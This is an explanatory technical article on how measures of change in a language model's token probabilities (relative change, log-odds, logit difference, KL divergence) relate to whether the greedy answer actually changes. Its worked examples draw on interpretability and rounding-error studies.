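# Probability-change metrics for language models: why a shift in token probability may leave the answer unchanged

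## How a language model's scores become an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. When researchers intervene on a model, for instance by switching off some of its internal units, they often report how much the probability of an answer changed. That probability can fall by almost a third without changing the model's answer.

In a study of where models store facts, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) switched off about four neurons per fact in BERT, a model that fills in a blank in a sentence. The probability of the correct word fell by 29% on average. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of edit to neurons linked to singular and plural forms, and it reversed which of two word forms was more probable in at most 5.2%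 of test items. The first experiment tested facts and the second tested grammar, so the two figures do not describe the same answers. The steps from a model's internal scores to the word a reader sees help explain how both results can hold.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models read and produce text in tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but a 12-word German title in that textbook comes to 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of all the tokens it can produce, typically tens or hundreds of thousands (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). At each step of writing, the model produces exactly one token from this vocabulary.

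For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The network first condenses the whole preceding text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It also holds a vector of the same length for every token. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit (some models add a further constant for each token). A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

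p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to 7.49. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

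Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If all four logits rise by 5, each exponential and the sum of the exponentials grow by the same factor, exp(5), which cancels when one is divided by the other. A single logit therefore means little by itself, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe its baseline as arbitrary. The difference between two tokens' logits is meaningful because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the four-word case, the logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than the logit of "the", so "all" is exp(0.3), or about 1.35, times as probable.

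Because the sum in the formula covers the whole vocabulary, a token's probability also depends on every other token's logit. Suppose an intervention raises the logit of "your" from 0.1 to 1.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probability of "all" drops from 0.44 to 0.35, but "all" is still the most probable token.

### Choosing a token

The softmax yields a whole distribution over the vocabulary. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses, picking one token from that distribution is a separate decision with its own rules. An invented example will serve here and in later sections. After the words "The capital of Canada is", a model assigns these probabilities:

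| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.60 |
| Toronto | 0.15 |
| All other tokens together | 0.25 |

For simplicity each city name counts as one token, and no single token in the last row is as probable as Toronto.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example it outputs Ottawa on every run, and it would do the same if Ottawa had a probability of 0.95. Even when two tokens tie exactly for first place, the choice is not random. Hydari and Iqbal note that the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically by taking the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary.

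Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. One way to do this is to give each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. Ottawa gets 0 to 0.60, Toronto gets 0.60 to 0.75, and the other tokens share the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.31 gives Ottawa and 0.68 gives Toronto. Over a thousand runs, Ottawa should come up about 600 times, Toronto about 150 times, and other tokens about 250 times. Some of those 250 may still lead to the right answer, since a token such as "the" could begin "the city of Ottawa".

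Greedy decoding gives repeatable results, but Jurafsky and Martin report that it tends to produce generic and repetitive text, and that sampling is more common for large models. Plain sampling can select unsuitable tokens. Each is very improbable, but a vocabulary contains so many that their probabilities add up. In Aboulalaâ's example, a model assigns 3% of the probability at every step to such tokens, so a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one.

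Users of models therefore usually adjust the distribution before the draw. The temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the leading tokens; a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and evens the probabilities out. For the four-word case Jurafsky and Martin give the following values:

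| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A temperature of T raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power 1/T. Ottawa is four times as probable as Toronto at a temperature of 1, sixteen times as probable at 0.5 and only twice as probable at 2. Temperature does not change the order of the tokens, so it does not affect greedy decoding, but it does change how strongly a given shift in the logits affects a random draw. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs that allow it generally use greedy decoding or something close to it.

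Another adjustment removes the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, Ottawa would rise to 0.80 and Toronto to 0.20. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

### Generating an answer and scoring one

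After the decoding rule selects a token, the software appends it to the text and uses the longer text as the input for the next step. It repeats this loop to produce longer answers. In the textbook case, "the" has a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for", but 0.77 at the next step if the first step selects "all". Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may first produce "Charles", and "Darwin" then becomes the most probable continuation. A different first token would have led to different probabilities at the second step.

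Many experiments skip this loop. The researcher supplies an answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. For an answer of several tokens, such as "Charles Darwin", this is the probability of "Charles" after the question multiplied by the probability of "Darwin" after the question and "Charles". The second probability is conditional on "Charles", even if greedy decoding would have started the answer with a different word.

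In this procedure, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a fixed text, never from its own output. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits the method to Williams and Zipser, who described it in 1989. It is the normal way to train a language model. Jurafsky and Martin compare such training to Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake before continuing. Researchers also use teacher forcing to test models. In the usual set-up, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes, the tester appends the reference answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text and reads off the prediction at each position of the answer.

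A model can do well on a teacher-forced test but badly when it generates text on its own. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures on models that researchers had edited to change particular facts. Every editing method scored lower when the model had to continue from its own output, because an early mistake became part of the input for later steps. Teacher forcing prevents this by supplying the correct token at each step.

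Scoring can also be limited to a few candidate answers. To classify the sentiment of a sentence, Jurafsky and Martin suggest comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and choosing the more probable one. Some third token, however, may be more probable than either. In the Canadian example, a test that compared only Toronto and Vancouver would select Toronto, but greedy decoding would still write Ottawa. Depending on the procedure, then, saying that an intervention "changed the answer" may mean that it changed the order of two supplied candidates, the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, or the text that the model eventually writes.

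### Continuous probabilities and a discrete choice

An intervention on a model's weights or neurons affects the token probabilities by changing the logits. The probabilities vary continuously with the logits, so a small enough change in the logits changes each probability only slightly. The greedy choice is one token from a finite vocabulary, so it either stays the same or switches to a different token.

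We can picture each possible probability distribution over the vocabulary as a point in a space. The space divides into regions, one for each token, in which that token is the most probable. Two tokens tie for the highest probability at the boundary between their regions. An intervention changes the token that greedy decoding returns only if it moves the point across a boundary. Ottawa's region contains every distribution in which its probability exceeds 0.5, since no other token can then match it. The region also contains distributions in which Ottawa has a probability of only 0.10, provided every other token has less.

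Arithmetic now resolves the puzzle at the start. A 29% cut takes Ottawa from 0.60 to about 0.43. The lost 0.17 must go to other tokens, but even if Toronto gained all of it, Toronto would reach only 0.32, so greedy decoding still outputs Ottawa. With sampling, the cut would be visible because Ottawa would appear in about 430 of 1,000 runs instead of 600.

The further the leading token is ahead of the next one, the larger the shift the greedy choice can withstand. Near a tie, almost any disturbance may be enough to change it. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one model with identical weights under different software and numerical precision. The greedy token changed on some prompts, mostly those where two tokens were nearly tied. Whether the answer changes therefore does not prove how large the shift was.

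This matters for working out which parts of a model contribute to an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda gave GPT-2 medium, an older and fairly small model, the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They replaced internal values at different layers with values from another run and tracked several measures. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, where the answer's logit overtook those of its last competitors, but did not reflect other changes that were visible in the continuous measures. They warn that a measure like rank may make a substantial contributor look unimportant because its effect alone crosses no threshold, or make one contributor look responsible for the whole result because it happened to be the one that crossed the threshold. For exploratory work they recommend continuous measures, and they trust the difference between two logits more than the probability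 of the answer.

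## Relative probability change and other ways to measure a shift

Continuous measures can detect shifts that don't change the chosen token, but they can give very different sizes for the same shift. When Ottawa's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.426, a researcher may report a change of −17.4 percentage points, −29%, −41%, −0.34 or −0.70, depending on the formula. None of the five formulas includes the change in Toronto's probability.

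### Measures of a single token

In the formulas below, p is the token's probability before the intervention, q is its probability afterwards, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Ottawa, 0.60 to 0.426 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | q − p | −17.4 percentage points |
| Relative change | (q − p) / p | −29% |
| Change relative to the smaller value | (q − p) / min(p, q) | −41% |
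| Change in log-probability | ln q − ln p | −0.34 |
| Change in log-odds | ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) | −0.70 |

Absolute change equals the change in how often plain sampling outputs the token. Relative change is the loss in probability divided by the starting probability. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies the relative-change formula to image models under the name "probability deviation".

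The third formula, from Niu and colleagues, divides the change by the smaller of the two probabilities, which treats rises and falls alike. Doubling a probability gives +100% and halving it gives −100%, whereas ordinary relative change gives +100% and −50%. The two formulas differ more for larger falls. A 29% fall in ordinary relative change becomes 41%, and a 90% fall becomes 900%. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same denominator.

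The change in log-probability is the logarithm of q/p, so it contains the same information as relative change on a different scale. Unlike relative changes, successive log changes can be added. Two successive cuts of 29% leave Ottawa with about 50% of its original probability, whereas adding the percentages would give 42%. The two log changes of −0.34 sum to the correct total of −0.68. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm, so −0.34 in natural units (nats) is −0.49 in base 2 (bits). *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports the change in negative log-likelihood in bits, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed. On that scale, Ottawa's fall is +0.49.

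Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, show that choosing between absolute and logarithmic change can affect which neurons look important. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the correct token at that point in the network. In the 32-layer Llama-7B, absolute change picked out neurons in layers 23 to 31, and log-probability picked out neurons in layers 17 to 31. In the earlier layers, the correct token's probability is still so low that even a large multiplication adds few percentage points. Switching off the ten top-scoring neurons had a similar effect under both measures, cutting the correct token's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2% when log-probability had selected them and to 10.0% when absolute change had.

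Log-odds compare the token's probability with the combined probability of all other tokens. Ottawa's odds start at 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5, and end at 0.426 to 0.574, or 0.74. The odds roughly halve, so the natural log-odds fall by about 0.7.

### Relative change in the study of model internals

Some of the largest relative changes in this literature are changes in a ratio of two probabilities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2 and similar models with prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse this ratio is p(he)/p(she). They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and computed the relative change in the ratio, which they call the total effect:

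total effect = (ratio after − ratio before) / ratio before = ratio after / ratio before − 1

In the paper's worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

An effect of 92.6 means that the ratio has grown by a factor of 93.6. Here that reverses the order of the two pronouns, but it would not always do so. If the ratio had started at 0.01, with "she" a hundred times as probable as "he", the same effect would have raised it to 0.94, and "she" would still have been more probable.

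To study a single neuron, Vig and colleagues left "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". The neuron's indirect effect is the resulting relative change in the ratio. They chose a relative measure because the ratios vary widely between sentences. With "man" as the subject, "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as probable as "she" across their 17 sentence templates. Dividing by the starting ratio puts the sentences on a common scale but gives great weight to those whose ratio starts near zero. In the small version of GPT-2, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones. The researchers suggest that stereotypes are stronger for the female professions. A stronger stereotype also means a smaller starting ratio, so the formula magnifies the difference.

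Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, extended the total effect to grammar. For example, they divided the probability of the wrong verb form, "confuse", after "The athlete" by the probability of the right form, "confuses". They then changed the subject to "athletes", which makes "confuse" the right form. The average total effects in GPT-2 for simple sentences were between 1,000 and 5,000.

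Numbers this large arise partly because the formula multiplies ratios from two sentences. If r₁ is the ratio of wrong to right for the singular sentence and r₂ the same ratio for the plural one, the total effect equals 1/(r₁ × r₂) − 1. If the right form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one in both sentences, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1, or 2,499. It is also 2,499 if the right form is 5,000 times as probable in the singular sentence but only half as probable in the plural one, where the model prefers the wrong verb. Finlayson and colleagues state that the total effect measures a margin, not accuracy, and they also report the ratios for singular and plural subjects separately. They had expected larger models, which choose the right form more often, to show larger total effects, but they did not find this pattern. A multilingual follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons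 in Multilingual Language Models* (2022), kept the relative change in the ratio as its measure.

Dividing by the smaller value resembles an earlier measure from research on arithmetic. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ran a model on two questions that differed only in their numbers. They copied one component's output from the first run into the second and recorded the probabilities of both answers. Their measure averages two terms: the rise in the first answer's probability, divided by its value before the intervention, and the fall in the second answer's probability, divided by its value afterwards. When the intervention works as intended, each denominator is the smaller value.

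Suppose the first result rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the second falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Each term is 100%, so the measured effect is 1, but the second result is still 15 times as probable as the first. Stolfo and colleagues found that differences in log-probability led to the same conclusions about which components matter for arithmetic.

Some later neuron studies use a different ratio, which measures how selective an intervention is. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) suppressed or strengthened the neurons they had linked to a fact, then divided the average probability change for relevant facts by the average change for irrelevant ones. They call the result an "editing success rate", although it does not count successful edits. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) use the same construction in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models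 for Long-Form Texts* and call it the Probability Change Ratio. Despite its name, it does not compare one token's probability before and after an intervention.

The ratio can be high even when the effect is negligible. In a test with questions in six languages, strengthening randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.08% for related questions and 0.04% for unrelated ones, a ratio of 2.0. On school subjects such as biology and physics, Chen, Dejl and Toni's method had a ratio of 4.4, with average rises of 77% and 18%. A simpler variant raised the probabilities much more, by 2,404% and 983%, but its ratio was only about 2.5.

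*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) measures the relative change in accuracy, which is the change in the share of correct answers divided by the original share. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative change is 25%, and at least 20 answers in every 100 must have changed. The probability of the correct answer, by contrast, may fall by 25% without changing any answers.

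### Small starting values and averages

A relative change cannot go below −100%, because a probability cannot go below zero. The largest possible increase depends on the starting probability p and equals 1/p − 1, which is 67% for Ottawa at 0.60 but 99,900% for a token at 0.001. If the token at 0.001 rises to 0.01, its relative change is +900%. That is still far below Ottawa's probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding would not choose it. Under plain sampling, it would appear about ten times in a thousand runs instead of once.

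The averages that Chen, Dejl and Toni report show this asymmetry. When they suppressed neurons, no average fall exceeded 87%, but when they strengthened neurons, one average rise was the 2,404% mentioned above. A probability can grow that much only if it starts below 4%, so the model must initially have given the correct option less than 4% probability on at least some of the questions behind this average.

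A few such cases can dominate a mean. Suppose the correct answer loses 10% of its probability in nine questions out of ten, and in the tenth it rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a relative change of +9,900%. The mean relative change is then +981%, while the median is −10%. It therefore helps when studies report both, as *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* does.

An alternative is to count how often a probability falls below some threshold. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes interventions on a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. On 48 of the board's squares, the intervention produced a logit difference 2.7 times as large as a control intervention did, and a probability difference twice as large. The target move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases with the intervention, against 0.76% with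 the control, a tenfold difference. The threshold measure separates the intervention from the control most sharply, but it also shows that such a large fall was rare.

### The argument for log-odds

Absolute and relative change both make differences between probabilities close to 1 look small. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Forbidden Facts*, where they told the chat version of Llama-2 to complete factual statements truthfully but forbade it to use the correct word. They wanted to know which components of the model suppressed that word. Forbidding the word cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, and many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

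Their main example is a token that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The following table sets it beside its mirror image, a fall from 1% to 0.0001%, and beside the rise from 0.1% to 1% discussed above. (For the mirror image the paper prints 0.00001%, which would be a larger shift.)

| Measure | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 0.0001% | 99% to 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | +0.9 points | −1.0 points | +1.0 points |
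| Relative change | +900% | −99.99% | +1.0% |
| Change relative to the smaller value | +900% | −999,900% | +1.0% |
| Change in log-probability | +2.30 | −9.21 | +0.01 |
| Change in log-odds | +2.31 | −9.22 | +9.22 |

The three shifts are almost equal in absolute terms. In log-probability, the fall from 1% is large, but the rise from 99% is tiny. In log-odds, as in absolute terms, those two shifts are the same size, but both are much larger than the rise from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds change of 9.22 is the amount by which a token's logit must rise to take its probability from 99% to 99.9999% if all other logits stay the same.

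Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Under the softmax, a token's odds are exp(z)/S, where z is its logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. If z rises by c and the other logits stay fixed, the odds are multiplied by exp(c), so the log-odds rise by exactly c. The effect on the probability depends on the token's initial probability. Raising a logit by 1 increases a probability of 0.001 by 171%, one of 0.60 by 34% and one of 0.99 by only 0.6%. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), which describes adapting a model by adding a learned constant to each token's logit, deals with the same complication. To show which tokens the method promotes, it reports the average change in their log-probability rather than the constants themselves.

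The theorem covers a change to one logit. An intervention inside the network usually changes many logits, and the change in log-odds is then the change in z minus the change in ln S. A token's log-odds can therefore fall even when its own logit rises.

Log-odds can also make a shift look more important than it is for a user. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) points out that a rise in confidence from 75% to 98% adds 2.8 to the log-odds, which looks large for a fairly moderate update. When a token's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, its log-odds increase by 9.22, but greedy decoding selects the same token before and after. With sampling, some other token appears once in a million draws instead of once in a hundred. Log-odds suit a researcher tracing how strongly a model's components raise or lower a token's probability,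 but they are less suitable for summarizing how the model's output changes.

### Measures that include a rival

All the single-token formulas share one gap. They use only the token's own probability, so they cannot show which other tokens gained what it lost. The logit difference fills part of this gap by comparing two candidates:

logit difference = z(Ottawa) − z(Toronto) = ln(p(Ottawa)/p(Toronto))

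At the start Ottawa is four times as probable as Toronto, and the logit difference is ln 4, or 1.39. Ottawa's fall to 0.426 can change it by quite different amounts:

| Where Ottawa's lost probability goes | Toronto afterwards | Logit difference afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to tokens other than Toronto | 0.150 | 1.04 | −0.34 |
| To all other tokens in proportion | 0.215 | 0.68 | −0.70 |
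| Only to Toronto | 0.324 | 0.27 | −1.11 |

Every single-token measure has the same value in all three rows, and would still have that value if Toronto had started at 0.35 instead of 0.15. In that case, spreading the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities would raise Toronto to 0.50 and change the greedy answer. A reported change of −29% is therefore not enough to determine whether the answer changed.

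Some studies divide the change in the logit difference by the starting difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a result of 1 means the intervention has made the two candidates equally likely, and a result above 1 means their order has reversed. The three rows of the table would score 0.25, 0.51 and 0.80.

The logit difference requires a choice of rival. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical multiple-choice questions, uses the strongest wrong option in the unmodified model as the rival for every intervention. This keeps the comparisons consistent, but the logit difference does not show whether a third option has overtaken both candidates. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original choice with the average logit of nine alternatives. The average can hide a strong rival. If one alternative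 rises by 2 and the other eight each fall by 0.25, the average does not change, even if the rising alternative has overtaken the original choice. The study also reports how often the most probable first token changes, which would reveal such a case.

A logit difference also doesn't show whether the favored candidate became more likely. In an experiment from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), amplifying part of a model's internal response to negation cut the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 nats. The log-probability of the alternative answer also fell, by 1.06 nats, which reduced its probability to about a third of its earlier value. The difference between the two therefore moved 7.2 nats in favor of the alternative, even though the alternative became less likely. Other tokens must have gained the probability that the two answers lost.

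### Measures of the whole distribution

Two common measures cover every token in the vocabulary. With P for the distribution before the intervention and Q for the distribution after it, they are:

total variation = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The formula includes a factor of one half because the sum counts this probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The total variation is 0.174 in all three versions of the fall in Ottawa's probability, whether or not Toronto's probability rises.

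KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, with each token weighted by its probability under P. It is 0.073 if the lost probability goes only to tokens other than Toronto, 0.061 if it is spread over all tokens, including Toronto, in proportion to their original probabilities, and 0.090 if it all goes to Toronto. Unlike total variation, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each under P, and 0.999 and 0.001 under Q, then KL(P‖Q) is 2.76 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.69 nats.

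Whole-distribution measures can rank results in the same order as relative change, even when the two give effects of very different sizes. Vig and colleagues recalculated their total effects on a set of sentences about ambiguous pronouns. They rescaled the probabilities of two candidate continuations to add up to 1, then used total variation to measure the shift. Both measures put five sizes of GPT-2 in the same order, but from the smallest model to the largest, the effect measured by relative change grew almost ninefold, from 0.118 to 1.049, while total variation grew by only about a quarter, from 0.358 to 0.456.

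Neither measure identifies which tokens changed in probability. Suppose Ottawa stays at 0.60 and Toronto at 0.15, but 0.20 of the remaining probability moves from some minor tokens to others. Total variation is 0.20, more than for Ottawa's 29% cut, even though the probabilities of the two leading answers have not changed. Grouping tokens into categories before the comparison hides shifts within a category. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* computes KL divergence over three categories: the correct answer, one selected wrong answer and everything else. With Ottawa, Toronto and all other tokens as the categories, the KL divergence in this example would be zero.

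## The margin a shift must overcome before the top token changes

How large a shift the greedy choice can withstand depends on the margin, which is the logit difference between the leading token and the runner-up. If the leader has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, then

margin = ln(p/q)

Ottawa at 0.60 and Toronto at 0.15 have a margin of 1.39, while two tokens at 0.40 and 0.35 have a margin of only 0.13. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that the leader's probability p alone sets a lower limit on the margin. The runner-up can have at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)), the leader's log-odds. For Ottawa this limit is 0.41. The actual margin is much larger because Toronto holds only 0.15 of the remaining 0.40.

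### When one logit changes

Suppose an intervention lowers the top token's logit by d and changes no others. Before the softmax rescales the values to add up to 1, the top token's value drops from p to p × exp(−d), while the runner-up's stays at q. The two tie when p × exp(−d) = q, that is, when d equals the margin. Any larger drop changes the greedy token.

The same threshold can be written as a relative change in probability. At the tie, the leader's share is q and all other tokens together still have 1 − p. The total is 1 − p + q, so the leader's probability is now q/(1 − p + q). Its relative loss is therefore

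1 − q / (p(1 − p + q))

Ottawa ties with Toronto when its probability has fallen by 54.5%, to 0.15/0.55, or 0.273. A 29% fall lowers its logit by 0.70, about half the margin, and does not change the answer. A leader at 0.40 with a runner-up at 0.35 ties after a fall of only 7.9%, to 0.368. The table gives the threshold for these and other pairs.

| Leader | Runner-up | Margin | Loss at which they tie |
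|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | 60.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 54.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 22.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 7.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 78.3% |

The leading token at 0.95 has more than twice the margin of the one at 0.10, yet it ties after a smaller percentage loss in probability. A probability close to 1 barely changes when its logit starts to fall, so the token loses much of its margin before the percentage loss becomes large.

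If only the runner-up's logit rises, it ties with the leader when its weight before renormalization has grown from q to p. Both tokens then have a probability of p/(1 − q + p). Toronto must rise from 0.15 to 0.41, an increase of 176%. Ottawa's probability also falls to 0.41, although its logit has not changed. This is a loss of 31%, compared with 54.5% in the first case, even though the margin was 1.39 in both.

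Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, point out that the leader's logit may fall while the runner-up's rises, so each has to move by only half the margin. If Ottawa's logit falls by 0.69 and Toronto's rises by 0.69, they tie at a probability of 0.35, and Ottawa has lost 41% of its original probability.

The percentage loss needed to change the answer therefore varies, even for a single pair of starting probabilities. A 29% loss would be enough to displace Ottawa if Toronto gained all of the lost 0.174 and another 0.11 from the remaining tokens. Ottawa would fall from 0.60 to 0.426, and Toronto would rise from 0.15 to 0.434. Ottawa must lose at least 16.7% of its probability before another token can overtake it, because no token can do so while Ottawa has more than half of the total. A leader at 0.40 can be overtaken without losing any probability,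 because a rival at 0.35 can reach 0.41 by gaining probability from other tokens.

### When many logits change

Interventions inside a network usually move every logit in the vocabulary. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. Leaving ties aside, the greedy token changes if and only if there is some other token v for which

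change in z(v) − change in z(leader) > z(leader) − z(v)

In words, some token must gain more on the leader than its original distance from it. Checking this requires the change in every logit.

Wu and Xu prove a simpler test. The range of the logit changes is the largest change minus the smallest, counting falls as negative. If this range is less than the margin, the greedy token cannot change, because it starts ahead of every other token by at least the margin and no token can gain more on it than the range. The greedy token therefore stays the same if every logit moves by less than half the margin. For example, if every change lies between −0.6 and +0.6, the range is at most 1.2, which is less than Ottawa's margin of 1.39.

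The top token can stay the same even when the range exceeds the margin. The shift may favor the token that already leads. If an intervention raises Ottawa's logit by 2 and changes nothing else, the range is 2, but Ottawa's lead has grown. The leading tokens may also move together. If Ottawa's and Toronto's logits both fall by 1.5 and the other logits stay the same, the range again exceeds the margin, but Ottawa is still four times as probable as Toronto.

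If the logits of Ottawa and Toronto fall together, a third token may overtake both. Suppose "the" starts with a probability of 0.10, so its logit is 1.79 below Ottawa's. Ottawa stays ahead of "the" if both cities' logits fall by 1.5, but falls behind it if they fall by 2. The logit difference between Ottawa and Toronto is 1.39 throughout.

Small random shifts rarely make a token other than the runner-up overtake the leader. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that when the logits receive a small amount of random noise, the chance of a flip is roughly proportional to the size of the noise, but the chance that a third token wins shrinks with the square of that size, because both it and the runner-up must be close to the leader. This fits an experiment by Du and colleagues, who compared a model's outputs in two number formats and recomputed logits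 more precisely wherever the two leading tokens were almost tied. Recomputing only the top two logits made the outputs agree as often as recomputing the logits for the whole vocabulary.

The range is also a loose test because it gives every token equal weight. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Wu and Xu used in their experiments, has 152,064 logits, and the largest and smallest changes are often in tokens that the model would almost never produce. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about other measures of distance between logits, because almost all pairs of tokens include an implausible one, and a large movement between two improbable tokens hardly affects the prediction. Wu and Xu also derived an upper limit on total variation from the largest logit change, but the actual total variation was, on average,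 only about 7% of that limit.

### Tests with rounding errors

Rounding errors can be used to test the role of the margin because they disturb the logits without changing the weights. Wu and Xu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded the logits for the first token of each answer. They compared a reference run in 32-bit numbers (FP32) with seven set-ups that differed in number format, in the software running the model and in how many questions it processed at once. Two of the formats, FP16 and BF16, use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits, so its rounding errors are about eight times as large.

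The median margin was 2.31, which makes the leader about ten times as probable as the runner-up. On 39 of the 500 prompts the margin was below 0.25, so the runner-up was at least 78% as probable as the leader. In five of the set-ups, two in FP16 and three in BF16, the top token changed only on these 39 prompts. It changed on three of them (7.7%) in each FP16 set-up, and on six (15.4%), seven (17.9%) and nine (23.1%) in the BF16 set-ups.

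The remaining two set-ups had larger errors. One rounded the model's weights to an 8-bit format, FP8, and did the calculations in BF16. The other used BF16 with "eager" attention. Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different positions in the text, and the eager version rounds an intermediate result that faster versions keep in higher precision. The table shows the number of flips by margin.

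| Margin | Prompts | Five FP16 and BF16 set-ups | FP8 weights | BF16 with eager attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 62 | 3 to 9 each | 19 | 22 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 62 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.00 or more | 376 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Averaged over the prompts, the largest change in any logit was about 0.03 for FP16, 0.26 for BF16, 0.97 for FP8 and 2.07 for BF16 with eager attention. It reached 14.35 on one prompt with eager attention. Larger changes overcame larger margins, so the ten flips at margins of 1.00 or more do not contradict the lemma. Rounding caused these flips rather than the eager method itself, since the eager and faster versions never chose different tokens in FP32.

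These results also show that the lemma is conservative. With a largest logit change of 0.26, it can guarantee an unchanged token only if the margin is above about 0.5, unless the range of the logit changes is known to be smaller. None of the three BF16 set-ups in the group of five flipped a token with a margin above 0.25, and at least three in four tokens with smaller margins stayed the same. A small margin makes a flip possible, but the disturbance must still raise another token's logit relative to the top token's by more than that margin.

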